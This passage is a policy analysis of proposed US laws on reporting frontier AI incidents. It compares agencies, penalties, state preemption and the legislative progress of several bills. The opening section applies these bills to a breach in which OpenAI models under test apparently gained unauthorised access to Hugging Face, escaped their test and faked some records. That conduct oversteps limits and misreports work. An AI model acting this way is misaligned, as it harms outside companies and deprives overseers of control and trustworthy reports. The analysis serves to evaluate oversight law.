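The AI Incident Reporting Act gives the clearest answer, provided that Commerce had designated the models. It covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems but exempts some behaviour in tests. To use the exemption, OpenAI would have had to show, among other things, that the models would not behave the same way in production. That would have been hard, because an agent that attacks an outside company to complete a test might well do the same to complete a customer's task.

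The exemption does not apply to cyber capabilities, so if earlier tests had already revealed what OpenAI's models could do, the company might have had to report it before the models reached Hugging Face. A report in June would have helped Hugging Face more than one in late July, but only if Commerce had passed on a warning.

Under the FRONTIER Act, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident would probably not apply. The rule on weights covers only a developer's own model, so it would not matter which files the agents reached at Hugging Face. Nothing reported about the breach suggests 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Reviewers found small-scale faking of records, but this probably would not show the higher catastrophic risk that the rule on deception requires.

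OpenAI's duty to report would therefore have depended on whether the incident counted as "loss of control". The company could have argued that its models were following the test's instructions, but the bill exempts tests only from its rule on deception, not from its rule on loss of control. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, which would favour reporting. OpenAI could also have argued that an unreleased model was not "used in interstate or foreign commerce", but that seems weak because the model had just broken into another company over the internet. The bill probably required a report, but an emergency law should not leave so many legal questions for a company to resolve within 72 hours.

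OpenAI would have had the best chance of avoiding a report under the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if officials had established that the exclusion for structured testing ended when the models escaped, OpenAI could have pointed out that the bill covers only models with outside customers and revenue, and an unreleased model has neither. If the other model was already on sale, it might still have had too little revenue to be covered, unless its earlier sales were large enough or the bill counts revenue from all of a company's models together.

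The sponsors' copy of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, although news coverage presented the bill as a response to it. This may explain why the bill applies so poorly to the breach. Lieu and Moran could fix the main problem by excluding only events that stay inside a test environment, and by applying the reporting duty to every powerful model that a covered company uses, whether or not the company sells access to it.

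S. 5616 and S. 2938 would not have required a report, because neither includes a duty to report accidents. Order 14110 did not require accident reports either, but the government might still have learned of this accident under the order, because companies had to share the results of safety tests and the accident happened during one. Under the proposed quarterly schedule, however, those results might have reached Commerce months later.

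### Is early notice worth the cost?

A notice on 1 March would have given officials six months before the laboratory released its model. They could have used the time to find testers with the right skills, ask how the laboratory was protecting the weights, or arrange to see the model before customers did.

Early notice would also make the other duties easier to enforce. An agency that doesn't know a model exists can't notice that the model is missing from a summary of internal risks, or ask why nobody has tested it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a training run that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not require anyone to tell the Secretary that the run was taking place.

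The most serious drawback is the risk of leaks. A government list of training runs, with their locations and finishing dates, would help a foreign spy decide which laboratory to attack and when, and help competitors predict each other's releases. The FRONTIER Act restricts reports on incidents and internal risks to officials who need to know, though state attorneys general could also receive them. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act exempt companies' reports from public records laws. Notices of training would need the same protection, but they would contain much less than the code and weights that the Energy Department could collect under S. 2938, and no one could use them to run a model.

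A short notice would place little burden on companies. Commerce's estimate for its whole quarterly scheme works out at roughly 330 hours a year per company if 15 had to report, and a short notice would take far less time. The paperwork from overlapping laws is a greater concern. If all three House bills passed, the laboratory might have to file three reports on the water accident, two with Commerce and one with Homeland Security, each with its own deadline and definitions. The AI Incident Reporting Act directs Commerce to minimise "duplication, and undue reporting burden", but Commerce could not waive a deadline in another law.

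Officials might also receive reports that they can't use. A notice that someone has started a run of 5 × 10^26 operations gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. Companies change their plans, stop runs that are going badly and start again, so an agency that required notice of every plan would receive many notices about runs that were never completed. Without technical staff, it would learn little from any of the notices.

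Late reports have a similar weakness if the evidence has gone. According to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Kill Switch Act would "preserve forensic records". The bill requires a company to keep a model's weights and activity records only after the company receives an emergency order. Until then, the bill would not stop the company from deleting the logs, even while it was preparing its 15-day report. Requiring the company to keep the records as soon as it becomes aware of an incident would add little burden and make its report much easier to check.

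The case for early notice is strongest if the notice is short. When a run starts, a developer could confidentially report its name, where it is training, how much compute it expects to use and when it expects to finish. When the run ends, it could report how much compute it actually used. The government would avoid most of the speculative plans that Biden's order would have collected, and officials could save detailed questions for the few models that seemed to need them. Adding such a notice to any of the five bills would take a paragraph.

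## Which agency would receive the reports, and what could it do to a company that stayed silent?

Three of the five main bills would require companies to report to the Commerce Department, one to the Energy Department and one to Homeland Security. Only S. 5616 would authorise money for the work. All five would impose fines on a company that broke their reporting rules, but none would impose prison sentences just for failing to report.

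| Bill | Agency | Head, and who appoints | Money authorised | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | New office in Commerce | Under secretary; president nominates, Senate confirms | $50 million | $1 million a day; ten years in prison for releasing a banned model | Under secretary fines; Attorney General can sue |
| S. 2938 | New program in Energy | Secretary of Energy; president nominates, Senate confirms | None | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | Penalty clause names nobody |
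| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary in Commerce | Secretary of Commerce appoints | None | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million and ten years in prison for defying an emergency order | Attorney General; participating state attorneys general for reporting violations |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce | Secretary of Commerce; president nominates, Senate confirms | None | $2 million per violation per day | Commerce fines after a hearing; Attorney General can sue |
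| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA, in Homeland Security | Director of CISA; president nominates, Senate confirms | None | $2 million a day; $20 million in connection with an emergency order | Homeland Security fines after a hearing; Attorney General can sue |

### The case for each agency

Commerce has the most relevant experience. Its Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips and sent AI developers the compulsory survey of January 2024. Commerce's AI testing body, CAISI, already examines models with the companies' consent. MeriTalk reports that the sponsors of S. 5616 wanted their new office to work closely with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Under the bill, the institute could have offered developers advice and technical help, while the office reviewed their models and fined them. That division makes sense, because a company is more likely to show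 testers an embarrassing weakness if the testers cannot punish it.

The drawback is that Commerce also promotes American business, so a secretary might have to decide whether to act on an accident report from an AI company the department is helping to win foreign customers. The department can be tough, as it was in June 2026, when its export directive led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models, but how tough it is depends heavily on its leaders. According to the Washington Examiner, Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, so without a statute a later secretary could presumably close it or reassign its staff.

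The Energy Department's strongest qualification is its work on nuclear weapons. Testers cannot judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a bomb unless they know the right answer, which is secret. The department's national laboratories have both staff who know it and supercomputers large enough for demanding tests.

Those qualifications are relevant to only part of S. 2938, though. Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Weapons scientists have no special insight into labour markets or civil liberties. In the statements FedScoop quotes, Blumenthal and Hawley argued for government testing in general and gave no reason for choosing the Energy Department.

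Congress could use the national laboratories without making the Department of Energy the regulator. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the department and NIST run a joint testing program with the laboratories and private companies. The laboratories would have charged for their work unless the Secretary of Commerce waived payment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

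Homeland Security is a natural choice for a bill about shutting systems down. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps protect power grids, hospitals and water systems, some of which may come to depend on the models the bill covers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have to consider whether slowing or stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, and CISA is better placed to judge that than Commerce or Energy. In 2022, Congress also gave CISA the job of collecting reports of cyberattacks from infrastructure operators.

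CISA knows less about biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. The government's main AI testers work in the Commerce Department. Homeland Security would consult Commerce before ordering a shutdown, but the bill does not require it to share ordinary incident reports. The testers might therefore first hear of a problem when Homeland Security was about to order a shutdown.

In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent body, which would have no industry to promote. None of the five bills would create one. Nicholas Reese objects to an extra layer of approval, but his objection applies less to an agency that only collects reports.

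A more serious objection to a separate agency is the time it would take to set up. S. 5616 put its office inside a department that already had lawyers, buildings and a payroll, and still allowed 180 days to open the office and a year to write its main rules. A separate agency would have to put those basics in place first. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use 25 times as much compute after two years.

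Commerce therefore seems the best place to send reports now, provided the law lets it use the Energy Department's laboratories and provides for sharing urgent reports with CISA. The official in charge would also need some protection from Commerce's interest in promoting the industry, and the FRONTIER Act offers very little.

### Should the Senate confirm the head of the office?

S. 5616 required its under secretary to have national security experience and Senate confirmation, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint anyone without a Senate vote. The Constitution permits this for lower-ranking officers, but it is unusual for an under secretary, because the Senate votes on Commerce's other under secretaries.

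Senators can use the public confirmation hearing to ask a nominee about ties to AI companies and plans for enforcing the law. They can reject a bad candidate or demand promises from a doubtful one. Confirmation also gives the official more standing in disputes with other agencies.

Senate confirmation can take months, whereas the Secretary could fill the FRONTIER Act's post on the day the bill became law. The president could still fire a confirmed under secretary, so confirmation would mainly make dismissal more conspicuous, and the replacement would face the same questions. An official appointed by the Secretary is easier to replace quietly, which matters if the official wants to pursue a company that the Secretary is courting. Congress could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by letting the Secretary name a temporary head while the Senate considers a permanent one.

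### An office with one line of law and no budget

The FRONTIER Act creates its under secretary in a single entry in the list of definitions. It has no section setting up an office, hiring staff or authorising money. Yet within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to:

- write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans;
- write the rules for licensing private assessors;
- define which changes to a model or safety plan are large enough to matter;
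- open a confidential channel for incident reports;
- open another for reports on catastrophic risk.

The 180 days would start before anyone held the job. S. 5616 gave its better-equipped office a year for comparable work.

The FRONTIER Act tells developers to submit incident reports "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary sets up, so until that mechanism exists, a company could argue that it has no way to comply. An administration that disliked the law could therefore suspend one of its main duties by leaving the Under Secretary's post empty. The other House bills have a similar weakness. Developers would have no duties under the AI Incident Reporting Act until Commerce designated their models, and the Kill Switch Act's 15-day reports would begin only after Homeland Security wrote a rule requiring them. A lawsuit might force a slow agency to act, but probably not quickly.

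Obernolte and Trahan could point out that their June draft also let the Secretary choose the head of CAISI, so they did not take a vote away from the Senate. They could also point out that private auditors and assessors would do much of the checking at the developers' expense, and that the Under Secretary could get advice from expert panels on whom to license. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the official's rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors wanted a small office.

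Even a small office needs staff who can judge whether an assessor's methods work. The June draft would have funded them from CAISI's budget and fees on assessors and large developers, but the July bill keeps only the registration fee.

Another bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, could supply some of what is missing. It is meant to improve coordination on AI risks across government and industry. A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days. The House also sent the FRONTIER Act to that committee, so its members could try to make the two bills work together.

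The arrangement fits together badly as drafted. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation would be responsible for the technical centre, while a new under secretary would receive the companies' reports, and the FRONTIER Act does not require them to work together. The simplest fix would be to give the new under secretary the budget and hiring powers that CAISI had in the June draft.

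### What a year of silence would cost

If a violation lasted 365 days, the fines would reach:

- $3.65 million for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act;
- up to $365 million under S. 5616, and at least $365 million under S. 2938;
- up to $365 million for each reporting violation under the FRONTIER Act;
- up to $730 million for each violation under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and up to $730 million for an ordinary violation of the Kill Switch Act;
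- up to $3.65 billion for defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, or $7.3 billion under the Kill Switch Act.

Whether a penalty applies per violation can matter as much as its amount. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that published no safety plan, hired no auditor, released a model without a report and hid an accident could owe $1.46 billion over a year for those four violations. S. 5616 appears to set one daily limit for each company, so a developer that ignored four duties might have owed no more than one that ignored a single duty.

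It is unclear whether each day of silence would count as a new violation. A company could argue that it broke a 72-hour deadline only once, at the end of the third day. If a court agreed, the maximum fine for a year of silence under the FRONTIER Act would fall from $365 million to $1 million. The sponsors could prevent this by adding that the violation continues until the company files.

The bill sets the fine for not registering at $10,000 a day but also allows $1 million a day for any violation of the same section, so it is unclear which fine applies. Courts usually apply the more specific rule, which here would be the $10,000 fine.

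The burden of these fines would depend on a company's revenue. The invented start-up from the discussion of thresholds had $20 million in revenue over three years, and 20 days of fines at $1 million a day would equal all of it. The invented laboratory earned $8 billion from one model last year, or about $22 million a day, so the same fines would cost it less than one day's revenue from that model. A full year of fines would take 4.6% of the model's revenue, enough to displease shareholders but not to threaten the company.

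A cap lets a judge or an official adjust for this difference, while the minimum in S. 2938 does not. Under that bill, the start-up would owe at least $10 million for handing over a file ten days late, even if it had tried to comply. Prosecutors might respond by not bringing such cases, so a severe minimum could weaken enforcement. The penalty also could not fall below the minimum for a company that corrects its own mistake. The Kill Switch Act handles this better, because Homeland Security would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. Without the prospect of a lower penalty, a company that has already kept quiet for months has a growing reason to continue.

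Some violations would still be profitable. The laboratory earns $22 million a day from its model, more than twice the FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily fine for ignoring an emergency order. Two other sanctions would compensate for the low fine. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed that the company had violated the order or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could also be fined up to $1 million personally for each violation and sent to prison, a penalty the company could not take on for them.

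No bill uses prison to enforce the reporting duty itself. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about something important, so an executive who signed a false report would face more personal risk than one who sent nothing. Congress could close that gap by making it a crime to deliberately conceal a reportable incident. The new crime should not cover honest misjudgements, because staff who feared prison for a late report might be reluctant to write anything down.

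### Who could act without going to court?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not fine a company for staying silent. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, would have to sue. A private assessor could refer some violations to them. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power, so the office could not legally compel a small developer to produce records of a suspected accident.

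State lawsuits would be an unreliable backup. A state would normally have to warn the federal government before suing. If a federal case then paused the state's, the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration could therefore protect a favoured company by suing it and agreeing to a small penalty.

The two incident bills give their departments much more power. Commerce could inspect records, take sworn testimony and order a company to file a missing report. It could then fine the company after a hearing, and would need the Attorney General only if the company refused to pay or comply. Homeland Security could also issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, impose fines. S. 5616 went further by directing its under secretary to fine violators, with no mention of a hearing.

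Fines that an agency imposes itself are quicker but easier to challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. An AI company might claim the same right. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that risk because its penalty cases start in court.

S. 2938 is the least clear about enforcement. A violator "shall be fined", but the penalty clause does not identify who would impose the fine or how. The Justice Department would presumably have to bring a case, so the Energy Department could demand a model's weights but could not act on its own if the company refused.

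### Which silences would an agency notice?

Some violations of the FRONTIER Act would be visible to the public. Competitors and journalists would soon notice if a company released a model without the required report or was missing from the public list of registered developers. A moderate fine should be enough to deter these violations, as long as someone is willing to collect it. The Under Secretary would also notice if a registered company's quarterly summary was late. Similarly, under S. 2938, Energy Department officials would notice if a company didn't provide something they had requested.

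Reporting is harder to enforce for accidents, stolen weights and undisclosed internal models. Suppose a laboratory learns that its weights were stolen and expects that reporting the theft would cost it $100 million in lost customers. If the fine for a year of silence is the maximum $365 million, reporting is cheaper only if the laboratory thinks the chance of being caught is above 27%. Doubling the fine to $730 million lowers that threshold to 14%. Judges often impose less than the maximum, which raises both thresholds.

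If the agency keeps the report secret, the laboratory's customers may never learn of the theft, and reporting it may cost the laboratory far less than $100 million. The provisions that protect companies' secrets could therefore persuade more companies to report than a larger fine would.

A higher chance of discovery would also discourage companies from staying silent. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits and six-monthly assessments might uncover a hidden accident at a large company, but the smallest developers it covers would face neither, and the bill would not protect their employees for exposing an accident. The AI Incident Reporting Act handles such cases better because it would apparently let Commerce inspect a company's records without prior evidence of a violation. A few unannounced inspections a year might deter more concealment than adding another million dollars to the daily fine, but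 the bill authorises no money for inspectors.

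## Should a federal reporting duty replace state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has debated. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the FRONTIER Act copies much of it. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would also preempt state rules of this kind, meaning that federal law would displace them. It set a federal ceiling, which displaces even stricter state rules. In November, Trahan proposed turning it into a floor, which would displace only weaker ones.

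### What the three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill as too burdensome. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that the law covers any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Covered companies have extra duties if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law does not say where a developer must be based, so California will probably apply it to anyone who sells AI products there.

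Covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety plan, review it every year, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

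New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

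The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft. DLA Piper noted that SB 315 was the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits.

### How much the FRONTIER Act takes from them

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic coverage | Trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations | The same |
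| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months |
| Safety plan | Large developers publish one | The same, with federal minimum requirements |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months | The same |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department |
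| Outside checks | None | Yearly audit; licensed assessor for the largest |
| Employees who report risks | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The two laws also use the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage to define a catastrophic risk. The federal bill's 72-hour deadline and its registration requirement match New York's, and its audits resemble those in Illinois.

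The federal bill is stricter on incidents than California's law, which counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deception.

The comparison is less favourable to the bill on safety plans. For example, a developer that earned $600 million last year and has spent $700 million on AI in three years has to publish a safety plan in California, but it would not meet the federal spending test. If the federal law displaced California's, the developer could take its plan off its website.

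### From a moratorium to a substitute

The first federal attempts would have blocked state AI laws without putting comparable duties in their place. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A version in that summer's budget bill would have taken federal money from states that enforced them. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove it. That November, a letter from the Office of Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, opposed an attempt to put a similar moratorium in the annual defence bill, and that attempt also failed.

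President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, Butler argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the order could threaten states with lawsuits and lost money but could not repeal their laws. In March 2026, Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reported on the GUARDRAILS Act, a Democratic bill to keep the order from taking effect.

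Federal pressure still mattered in Utah. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

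On 20 March, the White House published a framework for the law it wanted from Congress. The law would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). States could still enforce general laws, such as those that protect children, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The framework also opposed a new federal body to write rules for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A law that followed the framework could have ended California's incident reports without requiring any federal agency to collect them.

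Members of Congress began to offer federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. A summary from Marsha Blackburn's office describes a plan that would require frontier developers to report regularly to Homeland Security and would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk. The June draft of the Great American AI Act took a similar approach. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used them. The sponsors said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

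On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against state measures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but judged that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

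### What section 9 would displace

The sponsors narrowed the clause before they introduced H.R. 9925. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States could still pass laws that do not single out AI developers, and they could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had questioned the June version, now supports the bill, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

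The clause would probably leave California's protection for employees in place, because that protection governs how a company treats its staff, not what the company discloses. This matters because H.R. 9925 has no such protection of its own.

It is less certain which laws count as "new". The word could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would stay in force and the ceiling would apply only to later laws. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law, in which case a state could keep a rule only if it matched the federal one. The second reading is more likely. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws, and Section 9 bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which makes more sense if it covers existing laws. Even so, a company and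 a state could litigate the question for years.

The clause also covers more companies than the rest of the bill, because it protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. In the third area it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which need not be catastrophic. Suppose a state required the maker of a small medical chatbot to tell the health department when bad advice injured a patient. The federal bill would not require that report, because training the model took far fewer than 10^26 operations, but section 9 might stop the state from requiring it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, warned that the clause could reach beyond catastrophic risk and affect patients and consumers in this way. Limiting the clause to developers and incidents that the federal law covers would remove most of that danger.

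Because section 9 has no end date, states could not improve on outdated federal rules until Congress changed the law.

### Trahan's floor

Trahan's summary of 19 November 2026 proposes changing section 9 to "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The summary came without bill text, so the House has no such provision to vote on yet.

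The federal bill will have to specify how to decide whether a state law is more protective. California's SB 53 gives companies longer to report an incident than the federal bill does, but it protects employees and makes some mid-sized developers publish safety plans that the federal bill does not require. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it could reasonably find either one more protective. If it compared them duty by duty, California would lose its incident deadline but keep its safety-plan rule for companies the federal law leaves out.

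The second method fits the purpose of a floor better, but it would leave companies with a mixture of federal and state duties. Trahan could also apply the federal duties everywhere and leave all the state ones in place. This would avoid the need to rank the laws, but some companies would have to file similar reports twice.

### The case for one rulebook

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. If each state can set its own rules for developers, the strictest large state may in effect set them for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere have no say in them. During an accident, a developer might also have to report to several governments, each with its own form and deadline, when its engineers should be containing the damage.

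Obernolte says that developers need "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. States could still help enforce a single federal standard. In June, Trahan defended the draft as "cooperative federalism", in which state attorneys general would receive the confidential reports and share the power to sue (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026). H.R. 9925 keeps a version of this, so a state could enforce the federal duties even if it could not add any.

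The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a national standard for AI generally. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules could cost small businesses the most. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These difficulties are real but come mostly from other kinds of law. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions and cover few small businesses.

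CCIA's best-known figure has the same problem. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of reporting an accident to California's government.

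### The case for the states

States can point out that California already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. If Congress did pass a law that put a ceiling on state duties, and the law then went unenforced, the country would have less reporting than it has now.

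The FRONTIER Act is also good evidence that states give Congress something to copy. If the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 without risking federal money, and the Act's sponsors would have had no working law to borrow from. Rules in this field also go out of date quickly. Fiefia said of the June draft's freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Obernolte and Trahan cut their incident deadline from 15 days to 72 hours in the seven weeks between their draft and their bill.

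Butler argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If a company could not obey both federal and state law, federal law would already prevail under ordinary conflict preemption. He wrote in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that there was no evidence of AI companies being unable to comply with state laws. Even with SB 53 in effect, these laws do not contradict one another on incidents, because a company can meet a 15-day deadline and a 72-hour deadline by filing both reports within 72 hours.

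Fiefia concedes part of the argument for a national law. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state power over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. There is some tension between this position and his plan to reintroduce his Utah bill, which covers some of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act. But a state legislator who thinks the federal government should regulate these risks can reasonably support a state law until it does.

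### Lieu's position

Ted Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard". He objects to displacing them without one, and he was among the House sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act. In June, he and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the Obernolte-Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

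In November, Lieu asked industry whether it wanted the federal government or 50 states to regulate AI, but he also said that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set minimum standards and let states add to them. He seems to be betting that a strong enough federal law would leave states with little reason to do so. If he is right, companies would get most of the uniformity they want, but with no guarantee that it would last.

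### One incident under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act on 1 February 2027 and its reporting system is working by the end of July. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028, a large developer learns that it lost control of a model, which then changed settings in a hospital's network and injured two patients. The developer has shut the model down, so nobody is still in danger. Both California's law and the federal bill should cover this incident.

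| Law in force | Report to California | Report to Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| California's law alone | By 16 March | None |
| Federal ceiling | None | By 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Federal floor, comparing each duty | None | By 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Federal floor, after California shortens its deadline to 24 hours | By 9 a.m. on 2 March | By 9 a.m. on 4 March |

A federal ceiling and a federal floor would have the same effect on California's current 15-day deadline, because it is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. California's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal report and could sue if the company failed to file it, but the state's Office of Emergency Services would no longer have a right to its own copy.

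If California set a faster deadline of 24 hours for reporting every incident, a federal ceiling would void it. A federal floor would let it stand, and the company would have to file twice in three days.

If a court compared the laws as a whole and found California's more protective, the company might have to report to Commerce by 4 March and to California by 16 March. SB 53 already provides a way to avoid reporting twice. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and a developer can then choose to comply with that rule instead. Other states could copy this provision, which would spare companies most of the duplicate paperwork while leaving states free to require more.

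If the accident happened instead on 1 March 2027, a month after enactment, the company might not have to report the injured patients to either government. The Under Secretary would have until 31 July to open the federal reporting channel, but a ceiling would already have ended California's duty, on the more likely reading of "new". Carson objects to a longer version of this problem in H.R. 9925, where preemption would begin at once but the market for private assessors would take years to develop. Congress could prevent the gap in incident reporting by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it is working.

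## Why has no bill passed?

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a federal reporting requirement for frontier AI. The dispute over state laws is part of the reason, but most of the bills stopped in committee before that dispute had to be settled. The only reporting bill that a committee is known to have approved was from 2023 and was not specific to frontier models.

### How far each bill got

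Republican John Thune of South Dakota and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced that bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), in November 2023. Its duties depended on how an organisation used an AI system, so a company could have trained a model of any size without reporting the training run. Organisations that used AI in decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar matters would have had to send reports to the Commerce Department. For riskier uses, such as running critical infrastructure, they would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with federal standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

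| Bill | Introduced | Furthest recorded step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (Thune, Klobuchar) | November 2023 | Senate Commerce Committee approval | Expired January 2025 |
| S. 5616 (Romney and others) | 19 December 2024 | Introduction | Expired January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | 29 September 2025 | Referral to Senate Commerce | Pending |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June 2026 | Referral to House Energy and Commerce | Pending |
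| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Referral to House Energy and Commerce and House Science | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Referral to House Homeland Security | Pending |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | September 2026 | Request to pass it without a vote | Blocked by one objection |

A 2026 copy of Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral in the Senate as its latest action. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees and let the Speaker decide how long the second could consider it. In mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing.

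The last bill in the table came closest to passing a chamber. On 29 September 2026, its sponsor, Mark Warner, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once, without a committee stage or a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which ended the attempt (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

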